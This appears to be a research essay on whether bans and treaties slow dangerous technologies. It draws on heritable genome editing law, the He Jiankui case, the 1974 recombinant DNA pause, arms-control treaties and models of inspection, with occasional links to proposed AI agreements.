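*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) examined 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96 of them. Of these, 70 prohibited heritable editing, five more prohibited it with possible exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*. Rules on laboratory work were much looser. Eleven countries permitted it, 23 prohibited it (four of them with exceptions), 56 had no policy and six had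 unclear ones. The centre campaigns against heritable editing and two of the survey's four authors work there, but they published their underlying data.

The count needs some care because it includes guidelines and codes of conduct as well as criminal laws. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021), in *Response to Levrier*, explained that they had classified the texts as written, without predicting how a court or legislature might treat them. This matters for South Africa, where the survey found nothing relevant, but Soni (2024), in *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, points to a health law that forbids manipulating genetic material "to achieve the reproduction of a human being". The law bans heritable editing if "reproduction" means having children, but only cloning if it means copying a person. South African scholars have proposed regulating heritable editing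 instead of banning it, and Zou and colleagues describe the government guidelines of May 2024 as more encouraging than those elsewhere.

The United States bars heritable editing indirectly. About a decade ago Congress began adding a rider to its annual spending bills that stops the FDA from considering any clinical study involving gene-edited embryos. Such a study is illegal without the FDA's permission, so nobody can lawfully start one. The rider lapses unless Congress renews it every year. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft bill, and the full committee restored it within weeks. The 1996 ban on federal money for embryo research still applies, but private funders may pay for laboratory editing in most states.

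| Where | Editing embryos in the laboratory | Starting a pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| China | Legal after ethics review, up to 14 days | A crime since 2021 |
| Britain | Legal with a licence from the fertility regulator, up to 14 days | Illegal under fertility law |
| United States | Legal in most states, without federal money | FDA may not consider an application |
| Oviedo members | Mostly a matter for national law, but nobody may create embryos for research | Illegal under Article 13 |

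### What the scientists' summits said

Scientists have also issued declarations without legal force at three international summits. The organisers of the first, in Washington in December 2015, said that laboratory research on embryos should proceed under proper oversight, but that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it. In Hong Kong in November 2018, the organisers judged the risks "too great to permit clinical trials of germline editing at this time", but thought it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards such trials. In London in March 2023, the organisers said that heritable editing remained unacceptable.

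In March 2019, after the first known births of gene-edited children, 18 scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a fixed-length moratorium, perhaps five years, on using germline editing to start pregnancies. Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, was among them. They wanted governments to commit to the moratorium, and explicitly excluded laboratory research from it. No international agreement followed. The World Health Organization published recommendations in 2021, including one for a confidential way to report malpractice, and planned to review progress after three years. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* found no such review by the end of 2025.

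### He Jiankui's experiment

Just before the Hong Kong summit, He Jiankui, a scientist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He Jiankui had recruited couples in which the father had HIV, and had used CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene whose protein the virus uses to enter cells. Fertility clinics could already prevent fathers from passing HIV to their children, so the experiment exposed the girls to unknown risks for little benefit. A third child was born later.

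Chinese ethical guidelines had forbidden this use of embryos since 2003. In January 2019 investigators in Guangdong province found that He Jiankui had forged his ethics approval. He had also arranged for other people to take blood tests in place of the fathers, because China did not let people with HIV use fertility treatment. Zou and colleagues cite a professor at the Army Medical University who says that members of Chinese ethics committees often have several other roles and no relevant training, and that they have no clear supervision.

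Several scientists abroad knew of the plan but did not report it to any authority. The public found out when a journalist noticed the study in a Chinese register of clinical trials. The norm led to almost universal condemnation afterwards, but there was no system for detecting a breach.

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of practising medicine without a licence. It sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (about $430,000). Soni explains that China had no law against gene editing itself, so prosecutors had no other charge available. Breaking the 2003 guidelines carried no specific penalty.

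In May 2020 China added an article on human genomes and embryos to its civil code, and that December it made implanting an edited or cloned embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. Its ethical guidelines of July 2024 call any clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible and not allowed," but say it could be considered once scientists have settled the safety questions and society broadly agrees.

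Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist, came closest when he said in 2019 that he wanted to edit the same gene. After protests he changed his target to a gene that causes deafness, according to *Technical Problems and Ethical Concerns Regarding Gene Editing in Human Germlines*. The Russian authorities never approved the work, as Zou and colleagues report. Russia isn't a party to the Oviedo Convention, so the treaty can't have stopped him. More likely, the regulator didn't want to cause the next scandal.

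### Did laboratory research slow?

In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou published the first experiment on editing human embryos. The team used embryos that could not have developed into children because they had an extra set of chromosomes. *Nature* and *Science* rejected the paper, and the smaller journal *Protein & Cell* published it. Edward Lanphier, who ran an American gene-editing company, and his co-authors urged scientists not to edit the human germline, even in the laboratory. *Genome Editing in Medicine* notes that scientists nevertheless kept publishing embryo studies.

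Zou and colleagues cite a review that found more than ten papers in the five years after Huang's. Teams in China did most of the early work. *Designing Preclinical Studies in Germline Gene Editing* gives four early examples, two from China, one from Britain, and one by an American-led group with Chinese and Korean partners. These counts are too small and incomplete to show whether publication sped up or slowed down from year to year. But laboratory work continued after He Jiankui's conviction, even in China, where a team including Hui Yang published *Human 8-cell embryos enable efficient induction of disease-preventive mutations* in 2023.

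Base editing gives better evidence of a delay. Chinese researchers used it on human embryos in 2017, about a year after scientists in the United States invented it. The most prominent British and American embryo studies using the method appeared only in June 2026. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* quotes Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, who says a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American university laboratories. If so, the agreement did not cover everyone, since Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon had edited embryos with CRISPR by 2017. Such research also takes time, which explains part of the gap. IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* says the institute's chemists began preparing the editing proteins for the American study in 2021.

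That study came from Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University. His team edited one-cell embryos at two sites in the genome, chosen because they were already well studied. The embryos had no large deletions or missing chromosomes, but they survived only when the team injected the editor as a protein, and most were mosaic. The team thinks editing must happen between five and twelve hours after fertilisation to avoid mosaicism.

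In the British study, Bower and colleagues used base editing to switch off NANOG, a gene that helps to form the cells from which the body develops. Twelve of the 28 edited embryos began to form the hollow ball of cells that precedes implantation, about the usual rate for embryos in fertility clinics. The team found no loss of chromosomes in the samples it checked. It wanted to understand early development, and base editing let it do so without the damage that CRISPR causes.

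The two studies had different backers. The University of Cambridge (2026) names Wellcome, a large medical charity, as the main funder of the British one, with additional support from the publicly funded Medical Research Council and from Cancer Research UK. Egli could not use federal money, so he relied on the Prague institute, a New York foundation, a Korean fund and Genomic Prediction, a company that tests embryos for fertility clinics. Zimmer (2026) reported in *The New York Times* that Nucleus Genomics, another embryo-testing company, will support the next stage. The American funding bar didn't stop the research, but it shifted some of the choice of subject from public agencies to firms that hope to sell the results.

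Comparing permissive and restrictive countries gives only weak evidence about whether restrictions slow research. China, Britain and the United States all allow laboratory editing, and their scientists have done most of it. Canada and Switzerland ban it and have contributed little. But the leading countries already had large embryo-research communities before CRISPR existed, and their rules partly reflect that. It is also uncertain which countries have bans. *Technical Problems and Ethical Concerns* lists Sweden among them, although Fredrik Lanner of the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm told *Nature* in 2016 that he planned to edit human embryos, according to *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats genome-editing*.

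### The recombinant DNA pause of 1974–75

Biologists once halted some laboratory research. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours into a human gut bacterium, but postponed the experiment when colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

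The pause lasted about seven months, and no one is known to have broken it. In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, but they continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these principles into detailed rules for its grant holders. Some experiments had to wait for these rules or for suitable weakened bacteria.

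This pause was easy to keep for a few reasons. Few laboratories could do the experiments, the letter covered only a narrow set of them, and a conference to decide what came next was already planned. Several signatories were leaders in the field who were pausing their own work. They were also partly protecting themselves, since an escaped germ would first infect people who worked in the same buildings.

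The rules that replaced the pause were harder to keep, because by then teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used carrier DNA before the authorities had approved it, and later destroyed the material. In 1978 a Harvard team took its insulin experiment to Porton Down, a British government laboratory, because it had nowhere at home secure enough to satisfy the American rules. Genentech, a new company, won the race with DNA that chemists had made from scratch, which the rules did not cover. As years passed without an accident, the authorities relaxed the rules considerably. Human insulin from bacteria went on sale in 1982.

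The 1974 pause therefore stopped research itself, which none of the agreements on gene editing attempted, but it lasted only months. The moratorium on heritable editing has lasted much longer but restricts less. Nobody has the authority to end it, and there is no agreed way to measure whether the 2015 summit's condition, broad agreement in society, has been met.

### Companies and the 2025 moratorium call

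Interest in edited children returned quickly in 2025. That May, three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. In an editorial quoted by Undark, they estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would "take much more than a decade". In June about 100 people, including scientists, investors and would-be parents, met in Berkeley, California, to discuss changing the genes of embryos. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who had edited embryos in Oregon, told Undark that he had seen no sign of commercial interest in his six years in the field until several companies appeared that year.

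Biotechnology entrepreneur Cathy Tie's company, Manhattan Project, was the first to announce publicly that it would try to create gene-edited babies, according to NPR (2025). It was later renamed Manhattan Genomics and closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Tie then started Origin Genomics, which has promised to work only in the United States and follow its laws. By September 2026, it was testing its method in cells, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026). Preventive, whose investors include Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, says it wants to find out whether editing can safely prevent serious inherited diseases. Bootstrap Bio's pitch includes editing for intelligence.

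These companies could go abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates. At the Berkeley meeting, Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, suggested implanting edited embryos in another country and thought a well-funded team could do it in 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist in Oregon who now advises Preventive, said at about the same time that the technology was three to five years from being ready. Much of the gap between Berry's figure and that of the three societies arises because he was estimating how soon somebody could produce a child, while they were estimating how long it would take to learn whether the child would be safe.

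Patents are also an obstacle to germline editing. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses base editing and other CRISPR tools, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use for changing the human germline. Universities need no written licence for their own research, but companies do. The ban therefore applies to companies even in countries with no law on germline editing, at least where the institute's patents apply.

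No country has yet legalised heritable editing. The American rider was still in force when Undark surveyed the field in April 2026, although Manhattan Genomics had said it wanted Congress to revise the rider. NPR reported that some observers expected the Trump administration, which favours deregulation and fertility treatment, to be open to a change.

### Is the norm holding, or is the method not ready?

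Ben Hurlbut, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, says the American rider has "held a line" while people debate whether the restriction should be permanent. Heritable editing may instead be rare because it is dangerous and few people need it.

There is a strong case that germline editing is rarely needed. If both parents carry one faulty copy of a gene that causes disease only in two copies, on average three in four of their embryos will be healthy, and a clinic can test for one. Editing adds something only when every embryo would inherit the disease, for example because both parents have two faulty copies. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders estimated that such couples have fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. There may be up to 200 such couples with the blood disease beta thalassaemia in India, and thousands with sickle-cell disease in sub-Saharan Africa.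 Nearly everyone else can use embryo testing, which is already on sale. Patients can also be treated after birth, though this can cost millions of dollars per person, while Preventive's co-founder estimated that editing an embryo might cost a few thousand.

But neither lack of need nor the danger stopped He Jiankui, who chose a use with almost no medical benefit. Hundreds of other laboratories had the same tool, and thousands of fertility clinics could have transferred an edited embryo, so somebody else who wanted fame or money could have tried in the eight years since. Nobody is known to have done so. This is better evidence of a working norm, backed by law, than the absence of cloned children, because editing embryos is technically much easier than cloning people. As with cloning, though, secret births are possible.

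Mitochondrial donation is a useful comparison. It replaces the small amount of DNA that a mother passes on outside the nucleus, to prevent a group of serious diseases. *Ethical issues related to research on genome editing in human embryos* (Niemiec and Howard, 2020) notes that some scholars regard it as the first germline change in medical use. Britain legalised it in 2015, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births. The American rider also covers this technique, so no American clinic may offer it. In 2016 a New York doctor's team announced that it had transferred an embryo in Mexico and that a boy had been born. Patients wanted the technique, and the law determined which countries' clinics could provide it.

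Scientists' silence also suggests that the norm still has force. A 2026 column reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society reported that some researchers privately favoured editing embryos but were mostly too timid to say so, mindful of what had happened to He Jiankui. Public opinion is less clear. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country supported using gene editing to treat a baby's serious disease, but majorities in 16 called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

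The effects of safety concerns and of the norm can't be fully separated, because most of the statements give safety as a main reason for the ban. The companies appeared just as base editing was making embryo editing less destructive, as one would expect if danger had been holding people back. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research also loosened its wording, moving heritable editing from its list of prohibited activities to those "currently not permitted". The Oviedo Convention's ban doesn't depend on safety, so it would still apply if a reliable method existed, but the companies trying to develop one are mostly in the United States, which never joined.

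## What separates the agreements that held from those that failed

The agreements differ most in how much anyone wanted what they banned and in whether outsiders could detect violations. The Oviedo Convention's ban on heritable genome editing has held among its members, but few of those countries had anyone eager to break it. Governments and companies wanted to break some of the other agreements, and a few did so for years.

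| Case | What the agreement forbade | Could outsiders see a breach? | Military or commercial value | Substitute | Research | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (1972) | Development and possession | Rarely; defectors revealed the Soviet programme | Low for the United States, higher for Soviet leaders | Nuclear weapons | American offensive work had already ended; Soviet work grew | American stocks destroyed; Soviet results disputed |
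| Nuclear tests (1963, 1996) | Explosions above ground, then all explosions | Yes, except very small ones | High | Underground tests, later simulation | Continued, but wholly new designs became harder to trust | Arsenals remained |
| Missile defence (1972) | Nationwide defences; development of mobile and space-based ones | Mostly | Doubtful | Threat of retaliation | Continued at great expense | No nationwide defence until the United States withdrew |
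| Ground-launched missiles (1987) | Possession, production and flight tests | Mostly | Fairly high | Missiles on ships and aircraft | Skills survived | Almost none until a disputed Russian missile |
| Ocean fertilisation (2008, 2013) | Everything except legitimate research | Partly | Low and uncertain | Other ways to remove carbon | Paused before the rules and barely resumed | One large known breach |
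| Ozone-depleting substances (1987) | Production and sale above set limits | Yes, in air samples | Very high | Few at first, many later | Rose for substitutes | Nearly ended |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Use and transfer | Injuries yes, programmes no | Low | Guided weapons, dazzlers | Moved to dazzlers | No confirmed systematic use |
| Human cloning (1997–2005) | Creating a cloned child | Hardly | Low | Fertility treatment; reprogrammed cells in research | Research cloning declined | No verified child |
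| Germline editing (1997) | Changing a descendant's genome | Hardly | Low so far | Embryo testing | Continued, perhaps with some delay | Three known children |

No agreement in the table clearly stopped research that its sponsors still valued. Research on ocean fertilisation and cloning shrank, but the fertilisation experiments had paused before the rules existed, and cloning scientists had found an easier method.

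When other governments could detect a breach, they had a chance to respond. The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle its illegal radar after satellites found it, and China closed its illegal CFC-11 plants after air samples exposed them. Outsiders couldn't see into the Soviet germ-weapons institutes, and that violation lasted until the Soviet Union collapsed. Detection doesn't always save a treaty, though. The United States detected what it considered a forbidden Russian missile, Russia refused to give it up, and the INF Treaty ended.

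An agreement can also hold without monitoring if hardly anyone wants to break it, and monitoring matters most when what the agreement forbids is valuable. No inspector checks fertility clinics for cloned embryos, yet no cloned child is known to have been born.

### What pooled studies of treaties find

These few well-known cases can't show how treaties usually perform. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a much larger comparison, for which they and their colleagues collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries. Because the studies measured very different things, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). They then combined the 82 better studies.

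Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no measurable effect overall, either because they failed or because there were too few good studies to detect one. Some treaties may have done harm. The review linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to increases in child labour, possibly because repressive governments joined for the diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

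Outside trade and finance, only enforcement measures, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's institutions, seemed to improve a treaty's results. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no detectable difference. The Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty, fits this pattern because it has a trade penalty for countries that stay out. The Biological Weapons Convention and the laser protocol have nothing comparable.

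Effects were larger when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty put social pressure on governments. Selection could also explain the pattern, since a government may sign just when it has decided to change anyway. The American reversal on blinding lasers came during the negotiations, which supports the social pressure explanation, but Nixon's decision on germ weapons came more than two years before anyone signed the convention, which supports selection.

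The review provides little evidence about research. None of its six policy areas is science or technology, and its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, gives economic growth, health status and trade flows as examples of the outcomes it would compare. A treaty could slow a line of research for decades without changing any of these. Dugoua's study of the Montreal Protocol is unusual in counting patents and scientific articles.

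The finding on enforcement also bears on an older dispute, in which a 1996 article by Downs and colleagues criticized what they called the managerial school. The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes and others in this school had observed that states mostly keep their agreements without any threat of punishment. They argued that when states do break an agreement, the usual causes are vague wording, weak administration or economic upheaval, so the remedies should be clearer rules, technical help and openness.

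In reply, Downs and colleagues argued that most treaties demand little of their members, and pointed out that governments had strengthened punishment when treaties became more demanding. Under GATT, the main trade agreement after the Second World War, members approved retaliation only once, because the accused country could block it. When members agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation automatic unless every member objected. Enforcement may be rare because few treaties are demanding.

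The same article cites the Montreal Protocol as a shallow treaty. It quotes two economists, James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who thought the protocol merely recorded cuts that polluters were willing to make voluntarily. It adds that most of the cuts at that time came before countries ratified the protocol. This criticism fits the 1987 text better than the complete ban that followed. Foam makers in China later broke that ban, so by then the protocol required something that people would not have done voluntarily.

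### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty slow the spread of the bomb?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a better test than the laser protocol because many states had wanted nuclear weapons. It let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep theirs. Other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections, in return for help with nuclear power.

The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty's record looks very good. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS, only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has produced a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But states could choose whether to join, so this record may largely reflect which states were already willing to forgo nuclear weapons.

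According to *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023), Sweden could have built a nuclear bomb by the late 1950s but had given up the attempt by 1968. A small arsenal would have deterred little and might have drawn the country into a war. It would also have competed with the welfare state for money, and the governing party was divided. Sweden later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its promise not to build nuclear weapons, but the treaty can hardly have caused a decision the government had already made.

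Researchers have used statistics to try to separate countries like Sweden from those that the treaty restrained. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports on 13 of these studies. Six found that treaty members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to make a better comparison in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to join the treaty in a given year, then paired members with non-members that were very similar on this estimate and on other measures. A member had a 1.14 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a non-member had a 6.65 percent chance, nearly six times as high.

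The comparison is valid only if the measures capture how much each government wanted a bomb, and governments that want one have good reason to hide it. Some members never wanted nuclear weapons. Others joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies, or had a later government that regretted joining. Outsiders cannot tell these members apart. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. The treaty therefore probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, although the sixfold difference may overstate its effect.

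The treaty also had unusually powerful support. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) attributes its success to the superpowers, which protected states that complied and threatened those that didn't. A treaty that restrained the superpowers themselves would have no stronger states to enforce it in this way.

Another statistical study, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, treats proliferation as reversible. It finds that the non-proliferation rules discourage states from starting a weapons programme, but make states that already have one less likely to stop. It also finds that states with more of the underlying nuclear technology are more likely to seek a bomb, and also more likely to abandon the attempt, because they could restart easily. A government can give up a weapon more easily if it keeps the knowledge of how to make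 one, which may be one reason so many agreements leave research alone.

### Why monitoring can prevent an agreement

An arms race is expensive, and both sides would be better off if they could agree to keep the same balance of power without paying for it. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because a state could prove its honesty by letting the other side's inspectors go anywhere.

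One explanation is that inspectors learn more than they came to check. An inspector who looks for banned missiles at an air base also sees how well the base is defended. Monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance may therefore make the inspected state easier to attack.

They put this into a mathematical model. State A worries that state B will arm. In each period A either takes hostile action, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own, or offers B a settlement. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to arm in secret. If B arms, it either succeeds, which A notices immediately, or fails, in which case A may still catch it trying. Either way, B loses its reward for complying. Leaving out the discount on future gains, B will keep a deal only if

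(chance that B succeeds or gets caught) × (reward for complying) ≥ (chance that B succeeds) × (gain from the new weapons) − (cost of arming)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that secret arming has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, costs B 1 and would bring it a gain of 40. The right-hand side is then 10 percent of 40, minus 1, or 3. Suppose also that avoiding an arms race saves the two states 10 in total, so A can offer B a reward of at most 10. If A has only spies and satellites, which catch 5 percent of failed attempts, B has a 14.5 percent chance of losing the reward. The left-hand side is then at most 1.45, so B will cheat. If inspectors catch 30 percent of failed attempts, B's chance of losing the reward rises to 37 percent and the left-hand side can reach 3.7, so a deal is possible.

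But B now needs a reward of at least 8.1, which leaves A only 1.9. If the inspectors' discoveries make an attack worth more than that to A, A will be tempted to attack. B can foresee this, so it will refuse the inspectors, and there will be no deal.

Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 war. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The Special Security Office, whose job was to hide the weapons programmes, also guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off, which is too confident, since Washington had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone. But their account explains why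 a government with little left to hide would turn inspectors away.

The great powers limited battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 without any inspections, because spies and newspapers could hardly miss a ship that took years to build in the open. During the 1920s and 1930s, they never agreed to limit aircraft or armies. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so France insisted on inspections, and Britain refused them because they would have exposed its military weaknesses.

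Under the naval treaty, the powers could count each other's ships from a distance but could not weigh them. Downs and colleagues report that two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over their 33,000-ton limit, that a Japanese cruiser was 20 percent heavier than announced, and that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Coe and Vaynman reply that navies thought small excesses unimportant and would have noticed large ones.

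In the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that they could watch by satellite. The INF Treaty was an exception, because both sides accepted inspectors on their soil. Coe and Vaynman argue that the first round of negotiations failed because inspections seemed too revealing, and that the second succeeded because they seemed less so. Vaynman also argues in her 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, that new leaders or social unrest can make a rival uncertain enough to want an agreement, according to the New Books Network's page on the book.

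Better technology doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites, for example, can help a state both check an agreement and find targets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that agreements are harder to reach when military and civilian versions of a technology look alike and when the technology has spread widely through the economy. Biology has both features, while intermediate-range missiles have neither.

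Coe and Vaynman studied limits on weapons and armies, so their theory does not directly cover bans on research. By their reasoning, though, such a ban would be especially hard to monitor. They argue that inspections are most dangerous at sites that hold many other secrets, and few buildings hold more secrets than a weapons laboratory.

### Lists of success factors

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (CNAS, 2022) summarises two attempts by other scholars to list the features of weapons that states manage to control, and adds its own list.

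| Author | Features that affect whether a ban or limit succeeds |
|---|---|
| Sean Watts | Effectiveness, novelty, how widely armies have deployed the weapon, whether doctors can treat the wounds, disruption of the existing order, notoriety |
| Rebecca Crootof | Unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate effects, military usefulness, whether other weapons can do the same job, a narrow and clear ban, earlier treaties, public campaigns, how many and which states join |
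| Scharre and Lamberth | Military value, perceived horror, clarity of the rule, ability to comply, ability to check others, number of states needed |

All of them rank military value as the most important factor, and the cases in the table fit that ranking. The weapons that armies gave up most completely, blinding lasers and the American germ arsenal, were ones they barely wanted. Other factors also matter. Scharre and Lamberth point out that poison gas is useful even when it kills nobody, because enemy soldiers have to fight in masks. Yet states have mostly avoided using it against opponents who could retaliate with gas.

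Clarity is a weaker explanation. Scharre and Lamberth argue that complete bans do better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Limits on submarines and bombers failed in both world wars partly because crews could not obey them in practice. But the Biological Weapons Convention is a complete ban, and the Soviet Union's violation of it was the largest of any agreement in the table. Scharre and Lamberth still count the convention as largely successful because most states have complied. It looks much less successful as an attempt to slow development, because the Soviet Union had the largest programme and expanded it.

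They also find that an agreement's legal status hardly affects whether it holds. The cases mostly support this. Nearly every state has kept to the 1996 nuclear test ban, although it is not in force, while the Soviet Union broke the binding ban on biological weapons.

One recommendation for bans on new weapons is to define the forbidden purpose and avoid technical details, which soon go out of date. In 1899 states banned projectiles that spread poison gas but overlooked gas released from canisters, which Germany used in the First World War. The laser protocol bans laser weapons designed to blind, whatever their wavelength or power. But a government can deny that its weapon has the forbidden purpose, as the US Army did when it described its laser rifle as a device for disrupting binoculars and gunsights.

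These lists were drawn up after it was known which agreements had succeeded, and six or eight features are enough to explain almost any outcome. A prediction would be a better test. Crootof rejected the laser ban as a precedent for autonomous weapons, and states have still not opened negotiations on them. This supports Crootof only a little, because most attempts at arms control fail.

### Technologies that nobody built

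The cases above all involve agreements that people remember. Matthijs Maas argues in his Verfassungsblog essay that such cases give a misleading picture of technological restraint. Historians write about the weapons that states built and the treaties that collapsed, and mention proposals that nobody pursued only in footnotes. People who come across one of these proposals tend to assume it would never have worked.

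Maas has collected many examples of technologies that were abandoned or delayed. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans for radioactive "death dust". The Soviet government cancelled an early national computer network. By his count, states have considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. He also mentions that England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

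His argument about memory is sound, so the table of cases probably understates how often people leave technologies alone. It has much less bearing on agreements, because he credits treaties in only two of the ten groups of deliberately abandoned technologies he lists, space-based defences and weather control, and both examples are weak.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, reaches a similar conclusion about valuable civilian technologies. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators barred human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. She also notes that economic pressure is often weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939.

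Most of her examples are national rules, as are many of the examples that optimists about AI treaties cite. She observes that countries have held back from genetically modifying humans without explicitly coordinating. This slightly understates the role of the Oviedo Convention, but it fits China, Britain and the United States, which never joined the convention.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by Grace's organisation AI Impacts, collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mainly have fallen on others. Few of the cases in the table qualify. The American army expected little from germ weapons, and the Pentagon gave up blinding lasers partly to protect its own soldiers' eyes. Germline editing comes closest, because some clinics could probably sell it and the children would bear the risk.

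Protest has sometimes stopped research that no treaty covered. In 2021 a Harvard group planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden as a first step towards studying whether particles in the stratosphere could cool the planet. The flight would have released no particles. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, demanded that Harvard cancel it. About a month later the university's advisory committee put it on hold, and it never took place. Harrison estimates that protesters raised the probability of that outcome by 30 to 60 percentage points. He spent only a few hours on each case and has taken part in protests against AI, so his figures are best read as rough guesses, but the sequence of events supports his view that the protests mattered. He also reports that a Kazakh movement forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear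 tests planned for 1989, seven years before the comprehensive ban.

### Did a treaty end weather warfare?

The dates contradict Maas's claim that treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. The American air force began seeding clouds over Indochina in 1967, hoping to lengthen the rainy season and turn enemy supply routes to mud. The last flight took place on 5 July 1972, two days after *The New York Times* described the operation. The Senate called for a treaty in 1973, and the superpowers agreed in 1974 to discuss one. The Environmental Modification Convention opened for signature in May 1977.

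Publicity is a better explanation for the end of the flights, along with the withdrawal of American forces from the war.

The convention may still have discouraged a later government from starting again, but there is little sign that any wanted to. It bans hostile techniques only if their effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe, and it allows peaceful research. Complaints go to the Security Council, as under the Biological Weapons Convention.

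Peaceful research on changing the weather also declined in the United States, for reasons unrelated to the convention. In 1983 the government ended its long-running attempt to weaken hurricanes by seeding them, after scientists found that unseeded hurricanes went through the same changes. Cloud seeding for rain and snow continues in several countries. If it had worked reliably enough to flood a road on demand, governments would have had a stronger military reason to break the convention.

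### Have major powers given up a weapon they could not replace?

Emery-Xu and colleagues make the most pessimistic claim about the historical record. In studying which kinds of agreement might work for AI, they find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute.

Three arms treaties limited weapons that offered the major powers little military advantage at the time. The major powers agreed to give up germ weapons in 1972, when nuclear weapons already served the same purpose better. British analysts had concluded that germ weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of a hydrogen bomb. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, where they had little military use, and it restricted deployment but not development. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that would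 not have worked well enough to change the balance of power, and the United States withdrew when such defences began to look viable.

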